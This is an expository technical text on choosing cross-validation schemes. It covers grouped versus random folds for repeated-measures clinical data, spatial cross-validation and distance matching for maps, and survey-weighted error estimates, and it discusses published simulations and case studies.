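The choice of folds depends on whether the training data will include earlier labelled records from the person being assessed, not on whether the task is diagnosis or prognosis. Wilimitis and Walsh (2023), in *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation*, suggest record-wise folds for diagnosis at a given clinical encounter and subject-wise folds for prognosis over time, which is the reverse of Saeb and colleagues' advice. Either pairing can be right. A hospital may diagnose a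 regular patient whose earlier visits helped to train the model, or forecast the course of an illness in someone it has never seen.

### When the gap is small

Saeb and colleagues concede that random folds do no harm when the learner cannot represent the differences between people, but say they have yet to see such a case in biomedical data. Hornung and colleagues found something close to it in simulation. They generated outcomes for observation i in group m from

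y_mi = x₁ + x₂ − x₃ + b_m1 + b_m2·x₁ + e_mi,

with five inputs, of which the last two had no effect. The offset b_m1 shifts a whole group up or down, and b_m2 changes the effect of the first input within it. There were 10 or 50 groups of 5 or 25 observations. Hornung and colleagues switched the offsets and the group-specific effects on and off, used two levels of noise, and either let all the inputs vary freely or held x₁ or x₂ constant within each group. That made 96 settings, each with 100 simulated data sets. They fitted linear models and random forests and compared five-fold random and grouped cross-validation, repeated ten times, by mean squared error.

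When inputs varied freely and there were 10 groups, random folds gave slightly lower errors than grouped folds. With 50 groups, there was no notable difference. The number of observations per group and the amount of noise hardly mattered.

Hornung and colleagues show in their supplement that holding an input constant within groups changed the results and made the two learners differ. For random forests, the error was considerably higher under grouped folds in almost all settings. For linear models, a notable gap appeared only with 10 groups, and only if the groups had their own offsets or effects.

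An input that is constant within each group can identify the group. Suppose the groups are households and the input is family income, recorded to the last euro. Hardly any two households have the same income, so a forest can isolate a narrow band of incomes that contains one household and predict that household's own outcome level. This improves predictions for any other members of the household in the test fold. A new household's income falls between the known ones, so the forest has to use the level of a household with a similar income. This reduces accuracy even if households have no offsets of their own, because the forest must still estimate the effect of an income absent from the training data.

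A linear model has only one slope for income, so it cannot single out a household. But with ten households, the offsets may by chance rise or fall with income, and the slope then absorbs part of them. With 50 households, such correlations tend to cancel out. When every input varies freely within a household, neither learner can identify the household from its inputs, and the only remaining effect is each group's slight influence on the fitted model.

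Earlier studies had consistently found that random folds gave strongly optimistic performance estimates. Hornung and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to the data in those studies. In many of them, all of a person's records had the same outcome, so a model that could identify the person could predict the outcome. Others had few groups with many records each, which gives a model more data to learn from about each group. In Saeb and colleagues' simulation, the features also had a different distribution for each person, whereas Hornung and colleagues used the same distribution for everyone.

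The mild result therefore applies to a fairly unusual kind of data, because most records about people contain something that stays fixed, such as sex, height or address. Hornung and colleagues note that inputs shared within groups are common in official statistics. They compare two estimates without separately simulating the true error, but in principle the grouped estimate is the better choice for new groups. Using grouped folds does little harm where the gap turns out to be small.

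### Brain recordings and hop trials

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers usually cut each recording into segments of a few seconds to get enough training examples, so one person may supply hundreds of cases with the same diagnosis. A model trained on these segments may therefore be much more accurate for people it has already seen than for new people.

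Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, rebuilt two published neural networks and changed only how they split the data. The first network classified two-second EEG segments from 49 people with Alzheimer's dementia and 49 who complained of memory problems but had no measurable impairment. Its accuracy was 99.8 per cent when the researchers assigned segments to folds at random. When they kept all of each person's segments in the same fold, accuracy was 53.0 per cent, and the 95 per cent confidence interval (43.1 to 64.8) included chance.

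The patients in that experiment were on average ten years older than the comparison group (73.9 against 63.9), which is the confounding that Little warned about. If the network had done well on held-out people, age might have explained it. But the network had learned nothing about the disease or age that carried over to them.

Their second network looked for epileptic seizures in recordings from 14 patients, and its accuracy dropped from 79.1 to 65.1 per cent. This smaller drop fits the explanation from the simulations, because each patient contributed segments with and without seizures, so knowing the patient did not reveal the label. Random splitting could still help the network, because segments of one seizure landed on both sides of the split and seizures may look different from patient to patient. Of 63 published studies that Brookshire and colleagues examined, only 17 had clearly kept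 each person's data on one side of the split.

In *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, Aggul (2026) found much the same fall in two further EEG data sets with a simpler learner, random forests. He trained them on two-second windows from 121 children, about half with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and from 149 adults, 100 of them with Parkinson's disease. He measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies in the two classes.

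| Data set | Random windows | Held-out people |
|---|---|---|
| ADHD, 121 children | 95.6% | 61.0% |
| Parkinson's disease, 149 adults | 92.0% | 56.2% |

Consecutive windows overlapped by half in this experiment, so many test windows shared a second of signal with a training window. Part of the drop comes from this overlap and part from the model recognising people, but the design can't show how much each contributes. *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (2025) also reports strong differences between splitting by sample and by subject, based on over 100,000 trained models across four network architectures and three tasks.

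The effect can appear even when each person supplies only two recordings. Tougui, Jilbab and El Mhamdi (2021), in *Impact of the Choice of Cross-Validation Techniques on the Results*, used 4,926 smartphone recordings of people saying "aaah", two from each person, to detect Parkinson's disease. A support vector machine, which separates two classes by a boundary with the widest possible margin, reached an accuracy of about 73.5 per cent under random folds and 62 to 63 per cent under grouped ones. They also set aside a third of the people and checked both estimates against the model's accuracy on that group. The random-fold estimates were about 20 percentage points too high and the grouped ones about 10. For random forests, the random-fold estimates were more than 25 points too high and the grouped ones about 3.

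One other record per person was thus enough to produce a gap of about 11 points, even with more than two thousand people. The support vector machine's estimate was still 10 points too high with grouped folds, so grouping does not guarantee an accurate estimate.

Karbalaie, Abtahi and Häger's *Participant-Aware Model Validation for Repeated-Measures Data* (2026) compares ten learners on the same 623 sideways hops by 72 people who had undergone knee ligament surgery. Each person hopped between five and ten times, and the learners used joint angles and forces to predict who feared another injury. The label came from one questionnaire item, so it was the same for all of a person's hops. The accuracies of four of the learners were as follows.

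| Learner | Random 10-fold | One person held out at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Extra trees | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Logistic regression | 0.70 | 0.64 |

Extra trees (a method closely related to random forests) and nearest neighbours can memorise individual cases, and they lost the most accuracy when people were held out. Logistic regression draws one straight boundary, so it is less able to memorise individuals, and its accuracy fell by only 6 points. The gap between the best and worst of the ten learners was 21 points under random folds but 6 points with people held out. A team that relied on the random-fold estimates would have thought extra trees far more accurate than logistic regression, although the two were almost level with people held out.

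Even the lower figures may be too high, because Karbalaie and colleagues selected the ten input features by ranking them on the pooled data before any split. Data from the held-out people therefore influenced which features the models used. As they argue, a fixed set keeps the comparison between schemes fair, but it doesn't make the accuracies right for new patients.

### When the users are already known

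Some models are used only on groups that are already in their training data. Suppose an education authority has tested a random sample of pupils in each of its schools and wants to predict the scores of the other pupils. The training data includes every school where the model will be used, so random folds are right, as they were for further tests of the clinics' current patients. Hornung and colleagues recommend ordinary cross-validation for such cases.

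Predictions about a known person usually concern the future, and Saeb and colleagues reject random folds for those too. The analyst should train on the person's earlier records and test on later ones, as when predicting a patient's next visit.

Allgaier and Pryss (2024), in *Practical approaches in evaluating validation and biases of machine learning*, tried this on seven data sets from health apps, whose users repeatedly answered questions about tinnitus, mood, stress or symptoms of Covid-19. The task was to predict a user's next answer from the current ones. In one design, they trained a separate model for each user with at least ten answers, using the first 80 per cent of that user's answers for training and the rest for testing. This is the right test for an app that will keep serving the same people.

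They also trained shared models and compared folds that kept each user in a single fold with folds that followed the order of arrival regardless of user. Ignoring users raised the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of true cases found, by at most 5.5 percentage points in any data set and by almost nothing in one. A user's answers change from day to day, so recognising the user helps less in predicting them than in predicting a fixed diagnosis.

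A model for returning users can look accurate merely because people tend to repeat themselves, so it also needs a stricter comparison. Allgaier and Pryss compared their random forests with very simple rules, such as predicting that a user's next answer will equal the last one. That rule was the best of the simple rules in four of the seven data sets, and in some cases a simple rule did as well as the forest or better.

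A seizure detector may be used on new patients or on patients it has already seen. Some researchers train a separate detector for each patient, which makes the patient a known group. Brookshire and colleagues doubt that this is practical, since every new patient would first need a large set of labelled recordings. Where such recordings exist, holding out other patients would be irrelevant. Splitting segments at random would still overstate the detector's accuracy, because parts of the same seizure would end up in both training and test data. The detector will face new seizures from the same patient, so the analyst should hold out whole seizures, preferably the latest.

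Many services have both current and new users. If the haemoglobin model will make 60 per cent of its predictions for current patients and 40 per cent for new ones, neither kind of test fold alone matches how it will be used. The clinics can estimate the two errors separately and combine them in those proportions. With the earlier values of 0.27 for known patients and 1.25 for new ones, the expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.27 + 0.4 × 1.25, or 0.66. The separate figures are also worth reporting, because the expected squared error for a new patient is still 1.25.

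## How far apart should training and test locations be when a model makes a map?

Anyone who cross-validates a map has to decide how far the test locations should be from the training locations, because a place on a map can be any distance from the nearest measurement. When the test cases are patients, there is no distance to choose, since a patient's records are either in the training data or not. Ecologists and soil scientists have argued in print about how far apart the locations should be, because the choice can make the same map look useful or nearly worthless.

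The maps in dispute come from models trained on data from a limited number of sites, such as forest plots or air-quality stations. The inputs, usually satellite images and climate records, are available for every cell of a grid, so the model can predict the outcome in cells that nobody has visited. The deployment risk is the average loss over all cells of the map.

### How similarity fades with distance

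Nearby places tend to have similar values. Statisticians call this spatial autocorrelation and describe it with a variogram, which plots half the average squared difference between two measurements against the distance between them. The curve usually rises and then levels off at a distance called the range. Beyond the range, a measurement at one place doesn't help predict the value at the other.

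A model can borrow from neighbouring measurements much as it could borrow from a patient's other records, except that the benefit shrinks gradually. Suppose an outcome has a known mean and a variance of 1, and the correlation between two places d kilometres apart is exp(−d/20). The best linear prediction from a single station at distance d then has an expected squared error of

1 − exp(−d/10).

This is 0.10 at 1 km, 0.63 at 10 km and 0.99 at 50 km, where the station is almost useless. A case's prediction distance is its distance to the nearest training observation. If prediction distances are shorter in the test than on the map, the estimated error will be too low, and if they are longer, it will be too high.

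### Blocks, clusters and buffers

Spatial cross-validation methods keep test locations apart from training locations. Mahoney, Johnson and colleagues (2023) describe the main variants in *Assessing the Performance of Spatial Cross-Validation Approaches*. In blocked cross-validation, the analyst lays a grid of squares over the area and holds out the measurements in one or more squares at a time. In clustered cross-validation, an algorithm such as k-means groups the measurements by their coordinates, and the analyst holds out each group in turn. Clusters follow the layout of the data, whereas a square may contain places on opposite banks of a river.

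A buffer is a zone around the test data that the analyst excludes from training. Buffered leave-one-out cross-validation tests one location at a time and drops every training location within a chosen radius. Leave-one-disc-out cross-validation tests all the locations in a disc and puts a buffer around them. Analysts can also add buffers to blocks and clusters.

Without a buffer, a block's test locations are closer to the training data than the block's size suggests. In a block of 10 by 10 grid cells, with a measurement in every cell and training cells on all sides, the 36 cells along the edge are only one cell away from the training data. The average distance for the whole block is 2.2 cells. For a block of 20 by 20 cells, the average is just under 4 cells.

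### The case for keeping locations apart

Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, trained a random forest to predict forest biomass in central Africa. For the biomass data, they combined more than 190,000 inventory plots in five countries, containing some 11.8 million trees, into about 60,000 cells of 1 km. The inputs were nine satellite variables and 27 climate and terrain variables.

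With ten random folds, the model explained 53% of the variation in biomass (R² = 0.53), and its typical error was 56.5 tonnes per hectare. Ploton and colleagues then divided the cells into 44 clusters, each up to 150 km across, and held out one cluster at a time. R² fell to 0.14 and the error rose to 77.5 tonnes per hectare. Always predicting the average biomass in the training data gave an error of 82 tonnes per hectare.

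They also tested 1,000 cells one by one with buffers of up to 150 km. R² was 0.50 without a buffer, about 0.15 when the nearest training cell was about 50 km away, and close to zero beyond 100 km. Biomass itself was autocorrelated up to about 120 km.

A second random forest, given only each cell's coordinates, did about as well as the first at every buffer radius. The satellite and environmental variables could also predict a cell's coordinates with an error of about 25 km. The first forest had apparently used these variables to identify a cell's location, and was relying on the biomass of nearby training cells. Analysts often check a model's errors for autocorrelation, but that check would have missed this problem. The errors from the random folds had no autocorrelation because the predictions already reproduced the spatial pattern.

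Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, had already described how this can happen, using an imaginary lizard that spread through an archipelago from a single island. Neighbouring islands have similar climates and similar lizard populations, so a model can use climate to reproduce the pattern left by the spread even if climate has no effect on the lizards. Random folds cannot reveal the mistake because climate and location are correlated in the test data just as they are in the training data.

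Roberts and colleagues noted that few studies had checked whether blocked estimates were closer to the true error or merely higher. They therefore simulated species abundance on 100 landscapes of 50 by 50 cells, trained a random forest on each landscape and measured its true error on the other 99. Random folds greatly underestimated the true error, while blocks and buffers came considerably closer. Blocks had to be substantially larger than the range of autocorrelation in the model's errors, which was about ten cells, but a buffer as wide as the range was enough. This is probably because test cells at the edge of a block are still close to training cells.

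Mahoney and colleagues extended this simulation to compare many sizes of block, cluster, disc and buffer. The table shows the most accurate setting they found for each method, with sizes as a percentage of the landscape's side length. The last column gives the share of landscapes where the estimate fell within the middle 90 per cent of the true errors.

| Method | Most accurate setting | Mean estimated error | Estimates in the target range |
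|---|---|---|---|
| True error on other landscapes | – | 0.715 | 90% |
| Blocks | Nine blocks, buffer of 24% | 0.738 | 61% |
| Clusters | Ten clusters, buffer of 15% | 0.694 | 60% |
| Discs | Radius of 21%, buffer of 18% | 0.718 | 60% |
| Single cells with a buffer | Buffer of 48% | 0.524 | 7% |
| Random folds | Two folds | 0.475 | 2% |

In the best settings, the centre of the test area was 25 to 41 per cent of the landscape's side length away from the training data. The outcome was autocorrelated over an average range of about 25 per cent of that length. Mahoney and colleagues therefore recommend buffered test areas large enough that the outcomes at most test locations no longer correlate with those in the training data. However, splitting the landscape into only two blocks or clusters made the test areas too large, removing so much training data that the estimated error was too high.

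These settings can be identified as the best only in hindsight. Across all the settings tried, 37 per cent of estimates from clusters, 32 per cent from discs and 28 per cent from blocks were in the target range. An analyst who has one data set and doesn't know the true error could easily choose a poor setting.

The two studies disagree about testing single cells with a buffer, which worked well for Roberts and colleagues but gave error estimates that were far too low in the later comparison. Part of the difference may arise because Mahoney and colleagues appear to have calculated the root-mean-square error in each fold and then averaged over folds. In a fold with one cell, the root-mean-square error equals the absolute error, and a mean absolute error is about a fifth lower than the root-mean-square error if the errors are normally distributed. An analyst can avoid the problem by calculating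 a single root-mean-square error from all the held-out predictions.

In both simulations, the true error was the error on new landscapes, where no cell is near the training data. That is the right target for a model that will map an unvisited region, but not for one that will map the region where the measurements were taken. Roberts and colleagues accept that random folds may be fair when a model predicts only within the area where it was trained, although they recommend blocking wherever data are dependent. Mahoney and colleagues say they do not expect their results to carry over to the accuracy of a map.

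### The objection that separation is too pessimistic

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, start from the finished map. Once the map exists, it has one fixed error in each of its N cells, and its accuracy is a summary of those N errors:

RMSE = √[(1/N) Σ (ẑ(s_i) − z(s_i))²],

where ẑ(s_i) is the mapped value in cell i and z(s_i) the true one. A probability sample is enough to estimate this. The surveyor draws cells at random, with a known and non-zero chance for every cell, measures the outcome there and compares it with the map. If all cells have the same chance, the average squared error in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the average over the map.

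Survey statisticians need only draw the test cells independently of one another, which the random draw guarantees. Their argument holds even if neighbouring cells have similar errors or a drawn cell lies right beside a training site. Supporters of spatial cross-validation, by contrast, want test outcomes that do not correlate with the training outcomes.

A random subset of the existing measurements represents the map only if those measurements were themselves a probability sample of it. If most of the plots are beside roads, most of the randomly chosen test plots will be too.

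Wadoux and colleagues illustrated the point with an existing biomass map of a 928 by 1,642 km area in the Amazon basin. They treated the map as the truth, so they knew the error of every prediction. They drew 500 training cells on a regular grid, at random or in clusters, and repeated each design 500 times. Each time, they trained a random forest on 28 inputs and estimated its error with random folds, spatial folds, and single test cells each surrounded by a 350 km buffer, slightly more than the range of autocorrelation.

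A separate probability sample of 500 cells gave unbiased estimates that varied little. Random folds gave nearly unbiased estimates when the training cells were regularly or randomly spread, but overly optimistic ones when the cells were clustered. Both spatial methods overestimated the error, and the buffered one did so severely in all three designs.

If 500 training cells are scattered at random over the map's 1.5 million square kilometres, the average place is roughly 28 km from the nearest one. In the buffered test, the nearest training cell was at least 350 km away, more than twelve times as far. Removing such a large area from the training data can also remove its climate and soils, so the model has to predict under conditions missing from its training data.

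Wadoux and colleagues argue that spatial cross-validation has two contradictory aims, which are to place test locations far enough from the training locations to be independent of them and to avoid extrapolation. They conclude that using a probability sample is the only sound way to validate a map.

Wadoux and colleagues are right that probability sampling is the standard, and Mahoney and colleagues accept that such samples give unbiased estimates of map accuracy. But a probability sample requires new fieldwork, which may be too expensive or impossible in places that are hard to reach. Many maps use records that people collected for other purposes, and these records are often clustered. Wadoux and colleagues allow ordinary cross-validation as a fallback, but it failed on clustered data in their own experiment.

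A year later, the same four researchers and a colleague mapped biomass and soil carbon in western Europe from about 5,000 training points (De Bruin, Brus and colleagues, 2022, *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation*). They used five sampling designs and drew 100 samples with each. When the points were regularly or randomly spread, error estimates from random folds were within 10 per cent of the true error for nearly every sample. Spatial folds, made by clustering the coordinates, overestimated the error in those designs and in two clustered ones.

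The fifth design, which De Bruin and colleagues based on the layout of Ploton and colleagues' forest cells, enlarged to fit western Europe, had large gaps. Random folds greatly underestimated the map's error with this design. Spatial folds came closest to the true error, and even slightly underestimated it for biomass. For a map extending far beyond the surveyed forests, the R² of 0.14 from spatial folds was therefore probably a better guide than the 0.53 from random folds. The objection to spatial folds still holds for a region covered evenly by measurements.

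### The dispute on a single line

A small example shows how both sides can be right. Six stations stand along a straight road, at kilometres 0, 1, 2, 50, 51 and 52. The map has 53 predictions, one at each kilometre from 0 to 52, including six at the stations. Suppose the correlation fades as in the earlier formula and each prediction uses only the nearest training station.

| Situation | Mean distance to the nearest training station | Expected squared error |
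|---|---|---|
| The map in use | 11 km | 0.56 |
| One station held out at a time | 1 km | 0.10 |
| One cluster of three held out at a time | 49 km | 0.99 |

Holding out single stations gives an error estimate about a sixth of the true error, because each station has a neighbour 1 km away. Holding out a whole cluster overestimates the error by more than three quarters, because the test stations are then about twice as far from the training data as the most remote point on the map, which is 24 km from the nearest station.

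Matching the average distance would not be enough. Suppose the analyst holds out five of the stations one at a time and, when testing the station at kilometre 1, also removes its two neighbours from training. Five tests are then at 1 km and one is at 49 km, an average of 9 km, which is close to the 11 km in use. The estimated error is only 0.24. Of the 53 predictions on the map, 45 are between 2 and 24 km from a station, but this scheme tests none of those distances.

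No other split can test distances between 3 and 47 km either, because the nearest remaining station is always in the same cluster, at most 2 km away, or in the other cluster, at least 48 km away. The surveyor in Wadoux and colleagues' argument would avoid this problem, because ten points drawn at random along the road would mostly fall in the empty stretch, where most of the predictions are.

### Matching the whole distribution of distances

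Real data sets usually have enough locations to allow a wider choice of distances between training and test data. In *Nearest neighbour distance matching leave-one-out cross-validation for map validation*, Milà, Mateu and colleagues (2022) proposed nearest-neighbour distance matching (NNDM). This method chooses the training data in each round so that the distances from test locations to the nearest training location are distributed like the distances from map locations to the nearest measurement. For example, if half the map is close to a measurement, about half the test locations should be close to a training location. NNDM is not meant to make the test data independent of the training data, so the contradiction that Wadoux and colleagues describe does not apply to it.

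The method compares two curves. For any distance r, G_map(r) is the share of prediction locations with a training location no more than r away. G_cv(r) is the corresponding share of test locations during cross-validation. If G_cv is higher than G_map at short distances, the test has too many easy cases.

Milà (2026) explains in *Nearest neighbor distance matching Cross-validation in CAST* how the algorithm corrects this. It starts with ordinary leave-one-out cross-validation and compares the two curves. Where G_cv is too high, it removes training locations around a test location, so the nearest remaining one is farther away. It repeats this until the curves match. Some test locations end up with a wide buffer and others with none. When the measurements are randomly or regularly spread, the algorithm removes almost nothing.

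By default, the *nndm* function in the CAST software removes at most half of the training locations in each round. The analyst can also limit removal by stopping the matching at a chosen distance, such as the range of autocorrelation, beyond which extra distance should make little difference.

Milà's examples are maps of air temperature and fine-particle pollution in Spain. The 195 temperature stations are well spread, so matching removed almost no training data. In each round, the model still trained on an average of 193.9 of the 194 stations not being tested, and R² stayed at 0.91.

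The 124 pollution stations are concentrated in a few regions. On average, the algorithm removed about four of the other 123 stations per round, and R² fell from 0.35 to 0.19. The pollution map's true error is unknown, so the example shows how much the choice of method can change the estimate, but not which estimate is right.

Leave-one-out methods train one model per measurement, which takes too long for large data sets. *kNNDM CV* (Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version that uses k folds instead.

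1. Compare the distances between neighbouring training locations with the distances from the map's prediction locations to the training locations. If a statistical test finds no sign that the training locations are clustered, use random folds and stop.
2. Otherwise, group the training locations by their coordinates into q clusters. Do this for 100 values of q, from the number of folds up to the number of training locations.
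3. Where q is larger than k, merge the clusters into k folds. Line the clusters up along the direction in which the locations are most spread out, and give neighbours in the line to different folds.
4. For each candidate set of folds, calculate the Wasserstein statistic, W = ∫ |G_cv(r) − G_map(r)| dr.
5. Keep the candidate with the smallest W.

The Wasserstein statistic (W) is the area between the two curves, measured in units of distance. A small number of clusters (q) produces large, compact folds with long test distances, and a large q produces nearly random folds. In an illustration with two folds, W was about 205 km for 2 clusters, 19 km for 21 and 40 km for 99, so the algorithm would choose 21 clusters because they give the smallest W.

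On the line of six stations, W is 10 km when single stations are held out and 38 km when whole clusters are. Holding out single stations is clearly better by this criterion, but the two error estimates are about equally wrong. The estimate from single stations is 0.47 too low, and the one from clusters is 0.43 too high. W gives every kilometre the same weight, but in this example the error hardly rises after the first 30 km. A smaller W therefore indicates a better error estimate only to the extent that error keeps growing with distance.

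### Tests of distance matching

Linnenbrink and colleagues simulated an outcome across the Iberian Peninsula from climate data and trained random forests on 100 locations. They arranged the locations in five layouts, from strongly regular to strongly clustered, and drew each layout 100 times. Matched folds gave reasonably reliable error estimates for all five layouts. Estimates from random folds were unreliable on clustered data. Spatial folds overestimated the error for almost every layout, and their estimates varied most.

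They then kept all the candidate folds, good and bad, and compared each one's W with the error of its estimate. A straight line in W explained 66 per cent of the variation in the gap between the estimated and true root-mean-square error. This supports the idea behind the method better than the averages do, because it shows estimates getting worse as the match gets worse.

With 4,000 strongly clustered locations, the k-fold version also cut the time for choosing folds and training models from 4.8 days to 1.2 minutes.

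In a second simulation in *kNNDM CV*, Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues repeated the test on the European biomass data of de Bruin and colleagues, using 5,000 training points, with less favourable results. Matched folds gave reliable error estimates for every layout except the strongly clustered one, where both matched and spatial folds underestimated the error. W explained only 28 per cent of the variation this time. Linnenbrink and colleagues suggest that on a continental scale, differences in the inputs may matter as well as distances on the ground.

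The number of folds affects how well the algorithm works. For random and regular layouts, the paper recommends at least ten folds, since with fewer folds neighbouring locations often land in the same one. Strongly clustered data may need fewer folds, because a fold has to be large enough to contain a whole cluster. Two folds sometimes matched the distances best but gave an error estimate that was too high, because each model lost about half of its training data. Four or six folds worked better. This is the trade-off in the two-part principle, where making the test case more realistic makes the training set less realistic.

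Matching also ignores direction, so it can mislead if values change faster from north to south than from east to west. The analyst must know the prediction area in advance and repeat the matching if it changes. Regular layouts leave a small pessimistic bias, because matching can lengthen test distances but cannot shorten them. On a square grid of stations, each station's nearest neighbour is a full grid spacing away, but no point between the stations is more than 0.71 spacings from one.

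### The 2026 simulation

Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, revisited the dispute by reproducing Wadoux and colleagues' Amazon experiment, again with random forests and 28 predictors. They extended it to four sampling designs, in which the training locations were spread at random, left some parts of the area uncovered, formed clusters, or lay entirely outside the region to be mapped. For each design, they ran 100 repetitions and compared the error estimates from random folds, spatial blocks and matched folds with the true error over the whole prediction area. Linnenbrink and Meyer had helped develop the matching method, so the test was not independent.

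The distances in the folds differed from those on the map as follows.

| Training locations | Random folds | Spatial blocks | Matched folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread at random | Similar | Much too long | Similar |
| Some parts uncovered | Too short | Much too long | Similar |
| Clustered | Too short | Much too long | Similar |
| Outside the mapped region | Far too short | Much closer | Much closer |

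The accuracy of the error estimates depended largely on how well the test distances matched the prediction distances. Random folds worked well for the random design but generally underestimated the error for the others. In the first three designs, matched folds gave reliable estimates, while blocks tested predictions over longer distances than the map required, which tends to make the estimated error too high. A separate random sample of the prediction area served as the benchmark. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer agree with Wadoux and colleagues that only a probability sample can guarantee an unbiased estimate.

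They describe interpolation and extrapolation as the ends of a continuum. A point in a wide gap between clusters of training locations is inside the sampled area, but predicting there can be as hard as predicting in a new region. They measure where a map falls on this continuum with the Wasserstein statistic, which they use to compare the distances between neighbouring training locations with the distances from the map to the training locations. Random folds suit interpolation and spatial blocks suit extrapolation, but most real maps lie between the two.

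Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer place matched folds in the same category as the target-weighted cross-validation of Brenning and Suesse, which weights the losses instead.

In the fourth design, every cross-validation method underestimated the true error, even though blocks and matched folds reproduced the long distances much better than random folds did. A block held out in the sampled region may be as far from the training data as the new region is, but its climate, soils and forests will usually be more like those in the training data. The new region can have input values, or a relation between inputs and biomass, that appear nowhere in the old data, so no split of that data can test the model on them. The estimates were closer to the true error when the comparison covered only the model's area of applicability, the part of the map where the inputs resemble those in the training data.

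## What can be done when the sample is not distributed like the cases in use?

Weighting the test losses can correct for an unrepresentative sample, provided the sample contains every kind of case that the model will face. Rearranging the folds changes which data each tested model has learned from, but it can't correct for an unrepresentative sample, because cross-validation normally still counts every case in the sample once. For example, if half the firms in a survey are large but only a tenth of all firms are, large firms will supply half the test losses under any set of folds.

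### Known sampling probabilities

Surveys often overrepresent some groups on purpose. Hornung and colleagues give the example of estimating the average number of employees per firm. Large firms affect this average most, so statisticians may make the estimate more precise by selecting them with a higher probability, for instance in proportion to their revenue. A model that predicts employee numbers will probably make larger errors for large firms, in which case the plain average of its test losses will be higher than its average loss across all firms.

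Survey statistics has a standard correction for this, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Suppose the population has N units, unit i enters the sample with probability π_i, and a given model has loss L_i on it. The estimator divides each sampled loss by the unit's inclusion probability:

R_HT = (1/N) Σ L_i/π_i, summed over the sample.

A firm with a 1-in-20 chance of selection counts 20 times, once for itself and 19 times for similar firms that were not selected.

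To see that this estimate is unbiased, let I_i be 1 if unit i is in the sample and 0 if it is not. The estimate is then (1/N) Σ I_i L_i/π_i, summed over the whole population. The expected value of I_i is π_i, which cancels the π_i in the denominator and leaves (1/N) Σ L_i, the true average loss. Every unit must have a known, non-zero chance of selection, but the proof needs no assumptions about the model or the distribution of the losses.

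The weighting result assumes that the model is fixed. In cross-validation, the tested models also depend on the sample, so the result holds only approximately. The weights correct the mix of test cases but don't change the training data.

A population of 10,000 firms shows the size of the effect.

| | Small firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the population | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Firms in the sample | 50 | 50 |
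| Inclusion probability | 1/180 | 1/20 |
| Weight | 180 | 20 |
| Loss per firm | 1 | 9 |

The plain mean of the 100 losses is 5. The weighted mean is (50 × 180 × 1 + 50 × 20 × 9)/10,000, or 1.8, which is the true average over all the firms. Without weights, the analyst would overstate the error by a factor of almost three.

For a sample of fixed size n, the expected bias of the plain mean is

(1/n) Σ (π_i − n/N) L_i, summed over the population.

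In the example this gives 3.2, the difference between 5 and 1.8. The sum is zero if inclusion probabilities are uncorrelated with losses. A survey can therefore sample very unevenly without biasing the plain estimate, as long as the model performs equally well on units that are more likely to be sampled and those that are less likely.

When N is unknown, the analyst can use the Hájek estimator, which divides the weighted sum of losses by the sum of the weights. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, because multiplying them all by the same number leaves the estimate unchanged. The estimator has a small bias in finite samples, but Hornung and colleagues consider it a worthwhile alternative when inclusion probabilities vary widely. *svylearn* (Adetunji and Adetunji, 2026) describes software for survey data that uses it by default.

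The same weights also work without folds. *Estimating prediction error for complex samples* (Holbrook, Lumley and Gillen, 2017) uses them in an older type of estimate, the training error plus a penalty for overfitting. The paper shows that the weighted estimate converges on the true error in the population, and applies it to models of kidney function in a large American health survey.

### The cost in precision

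Unequal weights usually make an estimate noisier, because a few heavily weighted cases dominate it. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted observations that would give about the same precision:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

For the firms, the effective sample size is 10,000²/(50 × 180² + 50 × 20²), or about 61. The 100 sampled firms are equivalent to about 61 equally weighted ones.

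The formula assumes that losses are equally variable in both groups. If they are not, oversampling can improve precision. Suppose the losses have a standard deviation of 1 among small firms and 9 among large ones. A weighted sample of 50 of each then estimates the average loss as precisely as a simple random sample of about 450 firms, because it includes a larger share of the firms whose losses vary most. The figure of 61 describes how concentrated the weights are, and Adetunji and Adetunji caution that it cannot replace an uncertainty calculation based on the full survey design.

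Mistakes in handling weights can do more damage than the choice of folds. In *When Does Survey-Aware Cross-Validation Matter?*, Karim and Hossain (2026) report two such mistakes from their own early analysis of a survey of 32,980 American adults, whose weights averaged about 3,200. They passed the raw weights to a regression that checks whether predicted probabilities are correct. The software treated the weights as numbers of cases and, without a warning, returned slopes near 10¹⁴ instead of the correct 1.00. They also used the sum of the weights in a standard error formula that required the effective sample size, which made the standard error about 67 times too small.

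Surveys usually draw people in clusters, such as districts or schools, so an analyst may need weights and also grouped folds, which keep each cluster within a single fold. In the three health surveys that Karim and Hossain examined, grouping the folds changed the AUC very little, by less than 0.004. (The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random person with the condition higher than a random person without it.) People in the same cluster were barely more alike than people in different ones. The intraclass correlation, the share of variance that lies between clusters, was at most 0.043 for the outcomes and for a preliminary model's predictions. Karim and Hossain suggest insisting on grouped folds when the intraclass correlation for the predictions reaches about 0.1, a threshold they took from simulations.

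### Does the correction work in practice?

Hornung and colleagues tested the Horvitz–Thompson correction on simulated populations of 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 units. The outcome was

y = 5 + x₁ + x₂ + noise,

and three further inputs had no effect. The two useful inputs had very skewed distributions, so most outcomes were small and a few were very large. Units entered the sample with a probability roughly proportional to their outcome, and each sample contained one per cent of the population. Hornung and colleagues ran five-fold cross-validation ten times on each sample, with and without weights, and compared the results with the error on 200,000 separate cases. The learners were linear models and random forests. In a second version, they withheld x₂ from both.

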